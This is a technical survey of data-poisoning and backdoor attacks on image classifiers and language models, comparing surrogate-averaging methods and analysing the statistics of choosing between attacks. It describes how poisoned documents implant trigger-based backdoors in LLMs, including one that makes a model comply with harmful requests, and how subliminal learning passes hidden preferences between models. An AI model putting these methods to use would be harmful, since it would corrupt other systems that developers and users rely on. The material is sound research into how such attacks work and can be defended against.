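### Choosing data for a network that will train on them

Let $z$ be the changes to the images, $D(z)$ the resulting training set and $\omega$ a scenario, which here includes the starting weights, the order of the data and any settings the attacker doesn't know. The attacker's two-level problem is

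$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta(z,\omega))\bigr], \qquad \theta(z,\omega) \approx \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\bigl(\theta; D(z)\bigr).$$

The outer loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the trained network gives the target image the label the attacker wants. The inner loss $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss that the victim minimises. The second relation is only approximate because training ends near one of many minima, and $\omega$ determines which one.

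The attacks in this section are "clean-label", meaning the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The attacker may alter only a small share of the images, typically 1 percent, and may change each pixel by at most 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels.

For a support vector machine, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had a formula for how the trained solution shifts when the poison changes. Deep networks have no such formula, so to get the exact gradient, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, which Huang and colleagues put at about 100,000 steps. They also argue that using the exact gradient for one run would overfit the poison to that run.

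### MetaPoison: averaging over networks at different stages

Huang and colleagues look only a short way ahead, but from many starting points:

1. Create 24 surrogates with random weights and train each to a different stage. The first has barely started, and the last has been through the data more than 20 times.
2. For each surrogate, simulate the next two training steps with the poison in the data, and compute $L_{\text{adv}}$ at the resulting weights.
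3. Average the 24 losses and adjust the poison to lower the average.
4. Train every surrogate on clean data for one more epoch (a full pass through the data). Restart any surrogate that has reached the last stage from new random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 60 times.

The different stages matter because the poison acts throughout the victim's training. Huang and colleagues describe their objective as an expected value over starting weights and training paths. Of these attacks, MetaPoison is therefore the most similar to the attacks on Gaussian models that use sample averages, although in those the attacker samples from an explicit prior.

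In one test, poison designed on a single surrogate was ineffective, but success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. In another test, success over 100 victim runs was 51 percent when surrogates restarted from their original weights and 60 percent when they restarted from new ones. The choice between original and new weights resembles the choice between sample average approximation, which reuses one fixed set of scenarios, and stochastic gradient methods, which keep drawing new ones.

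With 1 percent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 40 to 90 percent of newly trained victim models, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Poison designed on a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on two other architectures, but poison designed on one of these, a VGG13, did much worse on the ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because their VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network.

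### Witches' Brew: matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues avoid simulating any training steps. Their attacker takes a surrogate with weights $\theta$, already trained on clean data, and computes two gradients. One is the direction that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. The other is the direction in which the poisoned images, with their correct labels, push the network. The attacker then alters the images to minimise

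$$1 - \frac{\bigl\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}(\theta; z)\bigr\rangle}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}(\theta; z)\rVert},$$

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. With several surrogates, the attacker averages this quantity over them.

The paper proves that if the two directions stay close enough throughout training and the training steps are small enough, each step the victim takes to fit the data also lowers the attacker's loss. But the attacker aligns the gradients only at the surrogate's weights, with no guarantee that they stay aligned at other weights. Not knowing the victim's weights is a handicap only because the changes to the images must be small. Without that limit, the attacker could turn the poisoned images into copies of the target, which would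 align the gradients at any weights.

Unlike MetaPoison, this attack works with a single surrogate. In a comparison on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, it succeeded 90 percent of the time, while MetaPoison with its 24 surrogates succeeded 42.5 percent of the time. With one surrogate, the attack succeeded every time when victims trained without random cropping and mirroring, but only 32.5 percent of the time when they used it. Against victims that used it, eight surrogates raised the success rate to 79 percent, and one surrogate reached 91 percent when the attacker also randomly cropped and mirrored the poisoned images while designing them. Random crops are also part of the victim's training, and sampling them takes far less computation than training more surrogates.

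The next table gives the success rates over 100 trials on victims with three architectures. The second and third architectures differ more from each other than copies of one network with different random seeds do.

| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

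The choice of surrogate architectures seems to matter more than the number of surrogate networks. Adding three more networks with the same architecture may have helped against victims with that architecture, but it did not help against others. Adding VGG11 surrogates raised the success rate against VGG11 victims from 8 to 35 percent.

### Sleeper Agent: retraining the surrogates on the poison

In the attacks above, the surrogates either train on clean data between adjustments or stay fixed. But the victim trains on the poison, so the distribution of its weights depends on $z$. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) therefore retrains the surrogates on the poisoned data several times while designing the poison.

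Their attack plants a backdoor, which makes the victim misclassify any image that contains a chosen trigger, a small colourful patch. For example, the victim classifies ordinary dogs correctly but calls a dog with the patch a cat. The patch never appears in the training data. Instead, the attacker uses gradient matching to alter ordinary images of the class they want the victim to output. They choose the images with the largest gradients because these affect training most.

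Without retraining, the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time with one surrogate, 65 percent with two and 75 percent with four. With four rounds of retraining, those rates rose to 85, 87 and 88 percent. Retraining one surrogate four times takes about as much training as preparing four surrogates once, and it gave a higher success rate. Going from four rounds to eight added only one percentage point.

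Souri and colleagues also tested transfer to other architectures:

| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Four, none with the victim's architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six, including the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

The attack that succeeded 85 percent of the time on its own architecture succeeded only about 30 percent on the other two architectures. The surrogates in the last two rows were not retrained, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of mixing architectures. Even so, the mixed collections did better on unfamiliar victims than the retrained single surrogate.

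### The same attacks under common conditions

Each of these papers used its own victims, limits and targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested older attacks and Witches' Brew under the same conditions, with 100 trials per test and a randomly chosen target in each trial. They first reproduced each older attack roughly as published and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision, an attack that makes the poison resemble the target in the network's internal representation, succeeded 92 percent of the time in its original setting but 4 percent when the victim was a ResNet-18. Another attack's success rate fell from 86 to 1 percent when victims used standard data augmentation and normalisation.

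Against victim networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew succeeded in 26 percent of trials on average, and none of the other five attacks exceeded 3 percent. Rates of 3 percent or less are little better than chance, because even without poisoning, a network with 95 percent accuracy gives a random image a particular wrong label about 0.6 percent of the time.

The benchmark also includes a setting in which the attacker can know almost every parameter. The victim takes a network already trained on other images, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer on the poisoned data. The table shows how often feature collision succeeded when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, and when the victim's network had a different architecture.

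| Images poisoned | One surrogate, victim's network known | One surrogate, other architecture | Several surrogates, victim's network known | Several surrogates, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |

Averaging over several architectures makes the attack somewhat worse on the known network and much better on others. With 250 poisoned images, designing on the known network alone is the better option only if the attacker is more than 79 percent sure that the victim uses it. At 79 percent, both options succeed about 77 percent of the time. If the collection included the victims' own architectures, averaging would help less against an architecture the attacker hadn't thought of.

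### What the attacker knows and what they can change

"Unknown parameters" covers several kinds of ignorance, with different effects on an attack. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials form the name of their framework, FAIL:

- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method, including its parameters.
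- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The first three resemble the components of knowledge that Biggio and Roli list. Leverage refers to control, and an attacker can have little of it even with a perfect copy of the model. For instance, someone trying to mislead a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit can post messages about a flaw but can't edit its official database entry.

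Suciu and colleagues also compared an attack's success on the attacker's own surrogate with its success on the victim. They tested an existing input-corruption attack on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 100 attacks in each condition.

| What the attacker lacks | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| One layer of the architecture | 99% | 10% |
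| 30 percent of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| The outer 32 percent of each image | 67% | 3% |

The attacker with the shallower surrogate would expect to succeed almost every time but would fail nine times out of ten. A weaker surrogate can be easier to fool than the victim, so an attack's success on the surrogate used to design it is weak evidence that it will work on other networks. To get a fairer estimate, the attacker can train additional networks and use them only for testing.

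### Transfer in recent attacks

Corrupted inputs still transfer only partly between architectures. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that images designed on a ResNet50 fooled that network 99.7 percent of the time. They fooled a deeper network of the same family 56 percent of the time and a Swin transformer, which has a very different structure, only 28 percent of the time. Images designed on another transformer, ViT-B/16, fooled each of the five other networks 47 to 54 percent of the time. For an attacker who doesn't know which victim they face, a surrogate that is less similar to some victims can therefore be the safer choice.

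*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) finds a similar divide for text classifiers. Poison selected with any of three transformers works well on the other two, but poison selected with an LSTM, an older type of network, generally works less well on transformers.

Other attacks depend much less on the surrogate. *CBV* (2026), a backdoor attack on models that process both images and text, uses a surrogate to decide which parts of an image to alter. Switching among four surrogates barely affected the attack's success, even though they highlighted different regions. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses no surrogate and derives its trigger from a formula based on assumptions about natural images. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poison for language models that works whichever model trains on it.

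*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack that only deletes training records. One version deletes the records without the desired label that are closest to the target, and it needs no surrogate model for most types of victim.

### What a handful of surrogates can show

Surrogates that differ only in their random seeds are samples from the distribution of models that the attacker's training procedure produces. If the victim uses the same procedure, averaging over more of these surrogates brings the attacker closer to the true expected loss. The researchers picked the architectures by hand, however, choosing ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 because they are common and differ in structure. An attacker who trains two of each and averages the results implicitly assigns each architecture a probability of one third,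 although nobody has estimated those probabilities. An attacker with better information about the victim could instead weight the surrogates with an explicit prior.

The surrogates can also share errors, because the attacker usually trains them on the same data with the same settings. A wrong setting then affects every surrogate, as it did for the attacker in the *Witches' Brew* test who ignored data augmentation. Adding surrogates reduces the noise from random seeds, but it can't be relied on to correct a mistake they all share.

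The evidence that additional surrogates help is also weaker than the reported averages suggest. In the MetaPoison test of new starting weights, the success rates were 60 and 51 percent. If each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

so the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +23 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call the improvement "modest but significant", but on this calculation a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

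In Witches' Brew, using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised success from 45 to 55 percent, and the same calculation gives an interval from −4 to +24 points for this gain. For Sleeper Agent without retraining, going from one surrogate to four raised success by 11 points, with an interval from about −3 to +26. All three gains are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect. Comparing results target by target might also narrow the intervals, since using the same targets for both attacks removes some of the random variation between them, but the published averages don't allow that calculation. The gain from adding other architectures to the Witches' Brew surrogates is clear for VGG11 victims, at 27 points with an interval from about 16 to 38.

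Repeated runs on the same target aren't independent evidence about new targets. Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely among 20 pictures of aeroplanes. Geiping and colleagues usually attacked ten targets and trained eight victims for each. For their attack that succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, 80 independent runs would give a standard error of 5 points. They calculate the error from the averages for the ten targets and get 12 points, because some targets are much easier to attack than others. With only ten targets, the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 60 percent. Adding targets would narrow this interval much more than training more victims for each target, which would have only a slight effect. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues draws a new target for each of its 100 trials.

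## Language models: when parameters matter and when they do not

Poison designed on one image classifier often fails on another, so attackers design it on collections of surrogates. For language models, whether poison transfers between models depends more on the kind of poison. In one large study, 250 documents of gibberish worked on models of every size tested, although they weren't fitted to any model's parameters. In other experiments, training on lists of numbers changed a model's preferences only if it had started from the same weights as the model that generated them. Averaging over candidate models adds little in either case, because the gibberish works without being fitted to any model and the numbers work only on models with the same starting weights.

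### Poison that nobody fitted to a model

An attacker can poison a language model's training data at either of two stages, pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

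Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mainly studied pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens.

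They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, and they trained each with three document counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. To measure success, they added the trigger to 300 test passages and recorded the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

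The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents make up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so their share of the data hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often a given number of poisoned ones succeeded. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose parameters OpenAI has never published.

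The number of documents needed is not quite constant, as the curves in Anthropic's summary of the study show. With 500 documents, the final rise in perplexity was between about 355 and 460 for models of all four sizes. With 250, the smallest model responded only after about three quarters of its training, when it had been trained on some 190 of the poisoned documents. Its final rise was about 240, roughly half that of the larger models. So 250 documents were probably not far above the minimum for that model.

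All 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor. If they were a random sample of the models a developer might train, we could be 95 percent confident that the success rate is above 88 percent. But they came from one team with one training recipe, and the largest was small by commercial standards. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In a related test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

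Later stages of training can remove much of the effect of poisoned pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoning with public discussions that favour one entity over another. When these discussions made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, a 65-million-parameter model preferred the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often. After instruction tuning, the increase was 7.4 points. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent of the effect after tuning.

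### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction, on the lists. The student also comes to prefer owls.

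Cloud and colleagues' original study found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In those tests, the teacher and student started from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues instead trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, the effect fell to nearly zero, as Draganov and colleagues report.

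Another experiment from the original study, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), shows the role of the starting weights more clearly in a much smaller network. The network has one set of outputs for classifying handwritten digits and another that receives no training signal. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights the teacher started from and learns to copy the teacher's unused outputs, using only unrelated inputs such as random noise. It picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify digits without ever seeing a digit.

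### Why the starting weights have to match

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose teacher and student both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On some input, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The student takes one gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. It moves by

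$$s = \eta\, J^T J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^T s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Therefore, on any input, the student's step never points against the teacher's change $\Delta$, and it points partly along $\Delta$ whenever the teacher's outputs on that input have changed. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step has the same effect to first order.

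The result is a square because the same matrix $J$ describes both models. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the product can be positive or negative. That student can still learn to copy the numbers, but the changes that let it do so may be unrelated to owls.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first update, and that later updates may diverge once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that gradient alignment persists through many steps of the digit experiment, run with 100 random seeds.

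Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for language models in which the instruction to love owls acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student a similar vector. Other models represent the same ideas with different vectors. When Blank and colleagues added such vectors to the open model OLMo, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under the corresponding instruction. When both models came from the OLMo family, however, the vectors improved the predictions in every test.

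The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's final parameters, because the poison works on the weights from which fine-tuning starts. If the victim starts from a published model, anyone can download those weights. The attacker may not even need to see them if they can generate text with the model, as customers can with GPT-4o, whose parameters OpenAI keeps secret. The main unknown is which base model the victim uses, and there are few enough plausible candidates for an attacker to list them and give each a probability.

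### Matching weights are not always enough

An attacker who guesses the right base model can still fail because of the victim's fine-tuning settings. Developers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

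In one test, Qwen named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 9 percent of answers at rank 4, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The rank with the largest effect also depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles). Removing the system prompt used in fine-tuning reduced the rate for wolves at rank 32 from 50 percent to 13 percent.

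Failing to see an effect also does not prove that the data cannot cause one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) found that some models that showed no subliminal learning under the usual procedure did show it when the student was trained differently, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors. The dataset already contained enough information to identify the teacher's instruction, but the student did not learn it under the usual training.

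These settings are part of the scenario, like the data augmentation in the image experiments. Averaging over them could help the attacker choose among datasets. Nief and colleagues report that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student, so some datasets from the same teacher work better than others. But averaging can't help if the effect disappears for every dataset when the victim trains all the weights.

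Most of this evidence comes from teacher and student models that start with the same weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026) studied 30 traits but tested only such pairs, leaving transfer between different models to future work.

### Selecting ordinary data with a surrogate

A similar effect does cross between models when the data are ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an existing preference dataset, in which each record contains a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. They write a system prompt $s$ that describes the behaviour they want, and use one model to compute

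$$\Delta(p, r) = \log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p],$$

which is positive if the instruction makes the answer more likely. Each record's score is $\Delta(p, r^+) - \Delta(p, r^-)$, and the method keeps the records with the highest scores. In one example, the dataset contains no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected records answers in Spanish.

A log-probability behaves roughly like the product of two vectors, one for the record and one for the instruction. Most records are only weakly related to the instruction, but their small pushes in its direction add up in proportion to the number of records. Unrelated pushes partly cancel, and if they are independent, their total grows only with the square root of that number.

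Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects transfer between model families. Hu and colleagues also found that the effects of records selected to encourage flattery or misaligned behaviour transfer to different student models. This is probably because different models learn largely the same relation between instructions and ordinary answers, whereas the link between a number and owls arises by chance from one model's weights.

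Transfer across model families can still be very uneven. Draganov and colleagues tested their poison on three further student models, and the share of answers that named the intended target, Ronald Reagan, ranged from 6 to 96 percent across them. In their experiments, the poison's share of the data determined its strength, whereas in the study of gibberish documents, the number of poisoned documents did.

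### Editing data by its influence on a surrogate

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record changed, without retraining the model. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use it to edit existing records. Let $f$ measure the behaviour the attacker wants, $L$ the training loss, $H$ its curvature and $n$ the number of training records. A small edit $\delta$ to record $z$ changes the behaviour by about

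$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta f^T\, H^{-1}\, \bigl[\nabla_z \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)\bigr]\, \delta.$$

The attacker finds the records with the most influence on $f$ and searches for small edits with the largest predicted effect. The attacker computes every derivative at the surrogate's parameters, so the prediction holds only for models close to the surrogate.

Rosser and colleagues first edited 100 of 45,000 training images. The probability of the target label rose in all 2,000 attempts, and the share of attempts in which it was the top prediction rose from 10 to 37 percent. The share started at 10 percent because they tried all ten labels on every image, and one of the ten always matches the top prediction. The effect transferred weakly and unevenly between two kinds of image network. Probabilities often rose by 0.2 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise,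 but those figures are the best of three images for each pair of labels, so the typical rise was smaller.

The language experiment used a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, and edited 100 documents to make it predict one animal in place of another. The target animal's probability rose more than other animals' did, but the ranking of predictions flipped at only about 0.1 percent of positions. The test was also easy, because the victim was the surrogate itself with its last 1,000 training steps repeated on the edited data. The transfer tests used image networks, so it remains unclear whether such edits carry over between language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can poorly predict the effect of actually changing the data.

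*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) did test transfer between language models, but with a different method. It examines which examples from a pool an attacker should poison when the trigger, target behaviour and number of examples are fixed. In three settings with Llama-3-8B, success ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending only on which examples were poisoned. The table shows the average success over the three settings when each method could fine-tune and test the model 1,500 times.

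| Method of choosing the examples | Average success |
|---|---|
| Random sets, keeping the best | 56% |
| Sets ranked by the strongest influence-based score | 56% |
| Sets ranked by a network trained on earlier results | 77% |

With this many tests, influence scores did no better on average than random search. The scores add up the effects of individual examples, but examples interact, and four copies of the best single example had no effect. On a smaller model, enlarging the search pool from 900 to 50,000 examples raised the influence scores of the chosen sets but cut their success rate from 36 to 16 percent.

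Muhamed and colleagues then tried the sets that the trained network had chosen on Llama-3-8B on nine other models. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for two of the behaviours, and on four for the third. Muhamed and colleagues see this as partial transfer, but the evidence is thin. If each comparison were a coin flip, the chosen sets would still win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time.

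### When averaging over models pays

The benefit of averaging can be measured against a simpler plan, which is to choose the best attack on the most likely model. If $z_1$ is that attack, averaging gains

$$\max_z \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(z,\theta)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(z_1,\theta)\bigr].$$

This is zero whenever $z_1$ also has the highest average. The example below uses invented payoffs for three candidate models, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and gives the attacker's expected utility under each plan.

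| Available attacks | Plan for the likeliest model | Average over all models | Learn the model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack yields 0.8 against every model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each model has its own attack, which yields 0.9 against it and 0 against the others | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Each model's own attack yields 0.9 against it and 0.1 against the others, and a compromise yields 0.6 against all | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

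The gibberish documents resemble the top row, where all three plans do equally well. It remains uncertain whether the documents reach the training data, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main constraint.

Number lists from a single teacher resemble the middle row. Knowing the base model gains the attacker 0.54. Averaging over models gains nothing because no attack works reasonably well against several of them, so an attacker who doesn't know the base model can only target the most likely one.

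Averaging helps in the bottom row, where it gains 0.18. For this to happen, the attack on the most likely model must do badly against the other models, and some other attack must keep much of its effect across all of them.

A poisoner may be able to create such a compromise by mixing data from several models. Suppose the attacker in the middle row takes a third of the poisoned numbers from each candidate model, and the three parts don't interfere. If a third of the poison has a third of the effect, the mixture yields 0.3 against every model, which is worse than targeting one model. Mixing is better if a third of the poison has more than 40 percent of the full effect. That may be unlikely for subliminal learning, since Rosser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vir and Bhatnagar that found a sharp threshold in the amount of poison needed.

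The choice of examples in *Pick Your Poison* could be a real example of the bottom row, because the sets differ greatly in strength and that strength seems to carry over only partly. Muhamed and colleagues scored each set on one model, mostly with a training method that removes the randomness of small batches. When they doubled the clean data, the chosen sets failed completely under that method, but training on the same data with small batches gave success rates of up to 71 percent for some seeds. An attacker who has the right model can therefore still misjudge a set from a single training run.

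## How many sampled models it takes to separate nearly equal attacks

An attacker can misjudge a poisoned dataset from a single training run, or any attack from a small sample of models. The closer two attacks are in expected utility, the more sampled models it takes to tell which is better. A short formula gives the number needed to compare two attacks.

### The chance of picking the better of two attacks

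Suppose attack A has a higher expected utility than attack B by a gap of $\Delta$. The attacker tests both in $N$ scenarios and picks the one with the higher average. A's lead over B varies from scenario to scenario, with mean $\Delta$ and a standard deviation that we can call $s$. The average lead over $N$ scenarios is then roughly normal, with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{N}$. The attacker picks A whenever this average is positive, so

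$$P(\text{picks A}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. To be right 95 percent of the time, the attacker needs $\Delta\sqrt{N}/s$ to be 1.645, which gives $N = (1.645\,s/\Delta)^2$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of scenarios.

The value of $s$ depends on how the attacker draws the scenarios. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two utilities and $r$ is their correlation across scenarios, then

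$$s^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

For example, the gap might be 0.01 and the standard deviation of each attack's utility 0.5, as it is for an attack that works (utility 1) half the time and fails (utility 0) otherwise. If the attacker draws separate scenarios for each attack, $r$ is zero, $s^2$ is 0.5, and the attacker needs about 13,500 scenarios per attack. If they test both attacks on the same scenarios and the outcomes correlate at 0.95, $s^2$ falls to 0.025, and about 680 scenarios are enough. The table shows the chance of picking the better attack in each case.

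| Scenarios per attack | Separate scenarios | Shared scenarios, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 74% |
| 680 | 64% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 74% | 99.8% |
| 13,500 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sharing scenarios (common random numbers) helps because a model that is easy to fool tends to raise both scores, and this effect cancels in the difference. Sharing reduces the number of scenarios needed even more for the two nearly tied two-symbol forgeries in the small hidden Markov model (average beliefs of 0.906 and 0.901). With the parameters at their true values and only the success of each change random, separating these attacks takes about 7,100 separate scenarios for each attack, or about 130 shared ones. Both attacks depend on forging the third symbol, so a failure there ruins both.

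Sharing scenarios can also increase the number the attacker needs. If A works only against one half of the plausible models and B only against the other half, their outcomes have a correlation close to −1. The attacker would then need about 27,000 shared scenarios, twice as many as with separate scenarios.

Vague beliefs can also raise the number of scenarios needed. In the small hidden Markov model, they made the attacker overestimate the divergence from forging a rare symbol, and they also make the estimate noisy. With a Dirichlet precision of 100, the log of the symbol's probability has a standard deviation of about 10 across the attacker's sampled models. Separating this attack from one that doesn't use the rare symbol, when their divergences differ by 0.1, would take on the order of 25,000 scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both attacks would hardly help, because most of the noise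 affects only one of them. With a precision of 10,000, that standard deviation is only 0.3, and failed changes become the larger source of noise.

An attacker poisoning a neural network must train another network for each scenario, so sampling that many is infeasible. An attacker who trains 24 victim models on each of two poisoned datasets can pick the better dataset with 95 percent reliability only if the success rates differ by about 24 percentage points. With 100 victims for each, the difference must still be about 12 points. Both figures assume success rates near one half. Using the same random seeds for both datasets may help, but probably less than in a hidden Markov model, since a small change in the data can make training produce a quite different network.

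Augmented probability simulation also needs large samples. It magnifies the better attack's small advantage by raising expected utilities to the power $H$, but each increase of one in $H$ requires sampling another scenario.

### Why the winning attack looks better than it is

The optimizer's curse is decision analysts' term for the tendency to overestimate the winner of a noisy comparison. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. A simulation error made some of that paper's figures wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider three options with equally spaced true values, and estimates with a standard error of 1.

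| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate of the option picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equal, which is also when the choice between them matters least.

The overestimate of the winning attack's utility grows slowly with the number of options. For 30 equally good options, it is about two standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 7,776, the number of possible sequences in the small hidden Markov experiment, it is about 3.8 standard errors. Suppose all 7,776 attacks are equally good, each utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker tests each attack on its own 10,000 scenarios. Each average then has a standard error of 0.005, and the winner looks about 0.019 better than it is.

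With shared scenarios, part of the error is common to all the attacks and raises or lowers their averages together, so it can't favour any one of them. If every pair of attacks correlates at 0.95, only 5 percent of the variance is specific to each attack, and the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.05}$, falling from 0.019 to about 0.004. The common error remains in the winner's score, with a standard error of about 0.005, but it is as likely to make the score too low as too high. Kleywegt and Shapiro show more generally, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, that the bias in large samples depends on the covariances between the best options and tends to be bigger when more options are optimal or nearly so.

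One remedy is to shrink the estimates towards their overall average, as Smith and Winkler's hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. The attacker treats the true expected utilities as draws from a common distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. If each estimate has an independent standard error $e$, shrinking multiplies its distance from the average by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+e^2)$. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the standard error is 0.005, this factor is 0.8, and an estimate 0.040 above average shrinks to 0.032 above average. When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinking corrects the attacker's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help them find the best attack.

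### A guarantee for a finite list of attacks

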